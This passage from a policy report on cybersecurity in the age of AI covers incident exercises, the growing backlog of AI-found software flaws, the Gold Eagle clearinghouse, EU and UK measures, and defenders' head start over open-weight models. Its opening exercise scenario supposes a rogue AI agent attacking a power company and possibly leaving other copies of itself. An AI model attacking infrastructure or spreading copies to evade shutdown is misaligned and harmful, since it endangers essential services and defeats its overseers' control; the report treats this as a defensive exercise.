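The reporting rules create a less obvious difficulty. Under the NIS2 Directive, the company must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The players may disagree about whether these periods began with the alarm or when the agent reached the substation link. The early warning should also indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. At 22:00 the company may not know whether the act was malicious, but waiting until it is certain would leave companies across the border without a warning.

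At 30:00, the players' only evidence that the agent has stopped is the developer's statement. They should check for stolen passwords and other copies of the agent before they reconnect anything. An exercise that ended with the attack would leave out this step.

### Does practice improve the real response?

The best-supported benefit of exercises is that they find specific gaps. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky report learning from exercises that their written reporting procedures left out some colleagues and outside contacts. Adding the missing people is clearly useful, even without a statistical study.

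The evidence that exercises improve later responses is much weaker. CISA's case for Cyber Storm, reprinted by HSToday, rests on remarks from participants, one of whom said, without any measurement to support it, that the exercise had improved their agency's security posture tenfold. In Cyber Coalition, one Irish team lost control of its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining it. This shows that the team handled that attack, but not that the previous year's exercise had made it faster.

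Comparing responses to real incidents would provide better evidence, but a faster response wouldn't prove that practice caused it, because organisations that practise often may also have more money and better staff. Researchers could partly address this by inviting organisations to take part in exercises in random order and comparing those that had already taken part with those still waiting. Testing both groups with small surprise drills would produce results much sooner than waiting for real attacks, which are too rare and too varied for a quick comparison.

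West and Gologorsky suggest tracking people's skills over time. In their invented example, an analyst completes a technical task with 50% accuracy in four hours, and 24 days later completes a comparable one with 75% accuracy in three. The comparison works only if the second task is just as hard and the analyst hasn't seen it before. It also gives little evidence of whether she can persuade a manager to cut off a substation.

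Critics' complaint that exercises rehearse plans everyone already knows is fair when the planners choose a familiar attack and let the players read the plan beforehand. A surprise can still expose a bad plan, as the open-weight model did halfway through RAND's discussion, without a cyber range or any code. West and Gologorsky also argue that teams don't need an exact copy of their own network to train well. For a small utility, a surprise during an exercise may be better value than such a copy.

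The complaint that organisers seldom publish failures is partly right. Reporters had to leave the House war game so that players could speak candidly, and CISA initially kept its first AI scenario private. However, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) is public and includes a participant list and a design summary. ENISA has promised after-action reports on Cyber Europe, and RAND published its findings without identifying which official had trouble with which problem. Organisers can similarly withhold names and details of unrepaired flaws while still reporting, for example, that four of ten companies failed to reach the developer within six hours.

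### Agreeing what counts as success

In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu proposes that agencies and infrastructure operators agree on criteria before they start. They would choose one essential service and decide what they expect to detect, which actions would contain the threat, and what evidence they can share with whom. Observers would then record four things:

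- How long did the decisions take?
- Did containment stop the attacker?
- How did the response affect the service?
- Did partners receive evidence they could use?

The power company detected the agent, so it would pass if an alert counted as a success. It fails on containment because the order came ten minutes late. Hsu wants reports to distinguish detection from containment and to state which systems the exercise left out. She also wants organisations to repeat the relevant test after each repair, because a closed repair ticket doesn't show that the repair worked.

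Common criteria would make results easier to compare, but scores would still depend on how hard each scenario was. Changing the scoring also makes it harder to compare results over time. In 2025, Locked Shields introduced new scoring that rewarded collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). A country whose score rose that year may have improved, or the new rules may have suited it better.

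If regulators judge companies by their scores, companies will choose scenarios they can pass. It would be safer to require a record, without scores, of what failed and whether a repeat test succeeded. For the power company, the repeat test could be a call at an inconvenient hour, with an observer timing how long it takes to find someone who can order the link cut.

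## Are weaknesses being fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Hsu recommends repeating a test after each repair, but the published figures show no repair for most of the flaws that AI models have found since April 2026. A flaw in a hospital's laboratory software, for example, stays dangerous until somebody has confirmed, reported and patched it and the hospital has installed the patch.

The largest published totals count flaws at an early stage of this process. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October. Dividing patches by flaws gives about 7%, but one patch can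 fix several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher. Neither article gives the number of users who had installed the patches.

### A growing queue

Anthropic's scans of open-source software have found flaws faster than maintainers are known to have patched them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, leaving 1,499 without a known patch. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, leaving 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers received reports of about 149 flaws a week and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched about 23 a week.

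If a is the number of reports a week, f the number of fixes and B₀ the backlog at the start, the backlog after t weeks is:

B(t) = B₀ + (a − f)t

With 149 new reports and 23 fixes a week, the backlog grows by 126 a week. The share of reports with a patch doubled between May and November, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at their current speed. If new reports kept arriving at the same rate, maintainers would have to work about six and a half times as fast to stop the backlog growing, and about ten times as fast to clear it within a year.

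In June, Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had patches. A slow queue is a more ordinary explanation, but Anthropic has not released enough detail to rule out others.

The backlog is probably smaller than 4,458, because some reports are wrong or repeat others, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Even if all of these were in the backlog, 2,385 flaws would remain, well above the figure for May.

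Other counts of the repairs are lower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. That comparison is harsh on maintainers, since nobody had yet told them about most of the findings.

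### What automated repair has to achieve

Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check a report, five to write a patch, and three to review, test and release it. At that rate, 23 patches a week take 230 hours. If a model wrote every patch instantly, the same people could handle 46 flaws a week, less than a third of the 149 that arrive. To keep up, they could spend only about an hour and a half on each flaw, so automation would have to take over most of the checking and testing too.

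The best test of automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

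The competitors repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found, which is a strong result, and models have improved a lot since then. But the organisers could check the patches against flaws they had planted themselves. Outside the competition, a maintainer also has to decide whether a patch will break something for users with unusual set-ups, and someone has to persuade organisations such as hospitals to install it.

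If the hospital's suppliers release six times as many patches, some of the backlog moves to the hospital, whose staff have more updates to test and more machines to restart. The work doesn't have to grow sixfold, because one update can contain dozens of fixes, but the hospital will probably need more staff or better tools for installing updates.

### The maintainers' complaint

Every false report takes time that unpaid maintainers could have spent on a real one. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. At that rate, they read 2.3 reports for each real vulnerability. If each report took two hours to check, checking alone would take four and a half hours per vulnerability, three times the time allowed for the whole job in the calculation above.

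Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the concern about false reports is a bit outdated. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), he says organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Glasswing's 94% confirmation rate supports him, and the outside firms whose checks produced that rate covered many projects, while curl is only one. But those checks don't help a maintainer who receives unchecked reports.

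Accurate reports can overwhelm people too, because a volunteer can quickly reject a false report but has to spend hours on a correct one. In July Cybersecurity Dive described volunteers facing a large number of AI-generated reports, some of them startlingly accurate.

Anthropic offers free scanning to projects that sign up. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each started a project to coordinate how flaws are handled. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security could also pay for maintainers' time. At ten hours per flaw and $100 an hour, clearing the backlog of 4,458 flaws would cost about $4.5 million. Those rates are hypothetical, but the estimate suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who know the code well enough to change it safely.

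### A flaw goes through Gold Eagle

The US Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Suppose a security researcher uses a model to examine an open-source library that the hospital's laboratory system depends on.

The first step is scanning code for weaknesses. Gold Eagle is meant to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, but it can coordinate only those who take part. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks coordinating the government's own scans is a more realistic goal.

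The researcher submits the flaw for validation through VINCE, a reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and looks for duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE. Analysts at the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, can take the case to the maintainers.

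Officials could help most when flaws are being ranked. If they know from intelligence reports that a criminal gang is attacking hospital laboratories, they can move this flaw ahead of one that would otherwise rank higher. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to write or install a patch. When one is ready, it should help get the patch to the operators who need it, or suggest another protection for machines that can't be patched.

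The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operative. The government has not named the participants. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to join, and Anthropic committed to doing so when the export controls ended. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many have patches, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sped up any repairs.

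Moussouris thinks a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable but doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Luta Security compares a disclosure programme that can't process what it receives to "an organism without a digestive system". A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather the government restore CISA's staff and its relationships with industry than build something new under the Treasury.

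Companies also need to know that sharing information won't get them into legal trouble. In July, National Law Review noted that the main legal protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

### What Europe does differently

The EU has a public database, a compulsory reporting system and a plan to give maintainers some help, but no equivalent of Gold Eagle.

| Measure | What it does for the flaw | State in early December 2026 |
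|---|---|---|
| EU Vulnerability Database | Publishes information about it | Operating, with upgrades planned |
| Cyber Resilience Act platform | Takes reports from manufacturers once attackers exploit it | Reporting compulsory since 11 September |
| Revised disclosure policies | Update the rules for private reporting as attackers start using AI | Requested by the Commission, with no deadline |
| Open-source campaign | Finds sponsors to help the maintainers | First pilot due by the end of December |
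| Grand Challenge | Develops AI to assist with repairs | Launch due by the end of December |

The compulsory reports arrive only once somebody is exploiting the flaw, and neither the database nor the platform gives maintainers more time. The European Commission wants ENISA to adapt both to AI-assisted discovery and connect them better with national and global databases. It also wants EU-wide guidance on which flaws to fix first, and a review of the international standards behind disclosure policies.

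The open-source campaign comes closer to addressing the real shortage. ENISA will make a preliminary list of components that critical infrastructure depends on, then match projects with sponsors such as governments, power companies and manufacturers. A sponsor might lend a project an engineer or pay for an AI model. ENISA will also catalogue AI services that help repair flaws. The hospital's supplier, for example, could lend the library's maintainers a programmer for a month, which would help them more than another list of flaws.

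Sponsorship is voluntary, and companies may prefer famous projects to obscure ones that matter just as much. Programmers from a sponsor also need time to learn the code, and the maintainers have to teach them. The Commission plans to expand the campaign if the pilot works, so it should decide beforehand what counts as success. The time from report to released patch would be a better measure than the number of sponsors.

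### What the British figures measure

The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how GC3, its cyber coordination centre, held weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search the government's public code for weaknesses. Nine organisations took part for a month and found 407. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time.

Teams designed their own methods. One team passed each program through six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanners first, then had models look for ways to combine the results into an attack. One of the most serious flaws let an outsider run code on a government build system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal the system's keys and tamper with the code.

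Infosecurity Magazine reported that the flaws were later patched, but the government's own account is narrower. It says that departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and the high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and that other protections already covered some of the weaknesses. The trial had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the 407 weaknesses the same staff would have found in a month with ordinary tools. The account warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing" and concludes that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model.

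In February, before Mythos Preview was public, the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reported that the median time to fix weaknesses in domain records, the internet's address book, had fallen from 50 days to eight. For other weaknesses, the median fell from 53 days to 32. The AI minister cited the cut from 50 days to eight in October, but it is unrelated to these trials. A monitoring service scans 6,000 public bodies with commercial and in-house tools, tells the right person how to fix each problem, and keeps checking until it is fixed. The government does not attribute the improvement to AI.

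| Result | Stage it measures | Credit due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 43 planted flaws repaired in DARPA's final | Patched, in a competition | High, since the systems worked alone |
| 129,000 flaws found by Glasswing partners | Confirmed | Probably high for finding them |
| 9,300 patches released | Patched | Unclear, since people may have written many of them |
| 407 weaknesses in British government code | Found, with the critical and exploitable high-risk ones repaired | Some, but there was no comparison group |
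| 50 days cut to eight | Repaired on live systems | None shown |

The only figure for repairs on live systems improved because of quick warnings and persistent follow-up, which a hospital can copy without access to any restricted model.

### After the patch

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, released a patch for two critical flaws. Cloudflare, which protects websites, had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that attempts rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement and later to millions. CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to install the patch. Organisations on old, unsupported versions had to upgrade first or take their systems offline.

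A company can also fix a flaw for some customers while others wait. Cybernews' *Ivanti's three-headed zero-day exploited in wild, CISA says patch now* describes attacks on Ivanti's product for remote access to office networks, which began on 3 October. Ivanti had found part of the problem and fixed it in a July release, but was still adapting the fix for other supported versions. A customer on one of those versions could have installed every available update and still been vulnerable.

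### When the head start runs out

The head start that early access gives defenders, in days, is:

H = L − (A + F + P + I)

L is the time an open-weight model takes to match the restricted one, A the time to get access, F the time to find the flaws, P the time to patch them, and I the time to install the patches.

AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days. ENISA waited 91 days for access to Mythos Preview, while a quick application might take 14. The British trials spent 30 days finding flaws. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, but the disclosure convention Anthropic describes allows 90 days. The British medians of 8 and 32 days are a reasonable guide to how long installation takes.

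| Lag | Access | Find | Patch | Install | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 8 | 144 days |
| 210 | 14 | 30 | 90 | 32 | 44 days |
| 120 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 32 | 30 days |
| 120 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 32 | −32 days |
| 210 | 91 | 30 | 90 | 32 | −33 days |
| 120 | 91 | 30 | 14 | 32 | −47 days |

If the lag is short and repairs take 90 days, defenders will be too late even with immediate access. If repairs take only two weeks, they can wait up to 44 days for access, less than half as long as ENISA waited.

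Attackers also need time to find flaws, which gives defenders a few more days or weeks. But other parts of the calculation are too optimistic. The median installation time is 32 days, so half the patches take longer to install, and the two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers have patched. A report added to Anthropic's queue in November would wait nearly four years if maintainers dealt with reports in order. They will probably deal with the most serious first, so many lesser flaws may still be unpatched when attackers have the same model.

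The lag also stops protecting anyone once a patch is public, because attackers can use models they already have to work out what the patch fixes. In the third row of the table, the hospital finishes patching 30 days before the open-weight model arrives, but for the 32 days before it finishes, anyone could study the patch and attack the hospital.

Maintainers can avoid part of this race by removing code that strangers don't need to reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects and found nearly 500 problems, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code without a password, even though the feature was off by default. A fix in version 10.6 stopped people who haven't logged in from reaching about 20% of the program's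 code, so any flaw there is now much harder to attack, even if maintainers never find it. The hospital can similarly switch off remote login on any scanner that doesn't need it.
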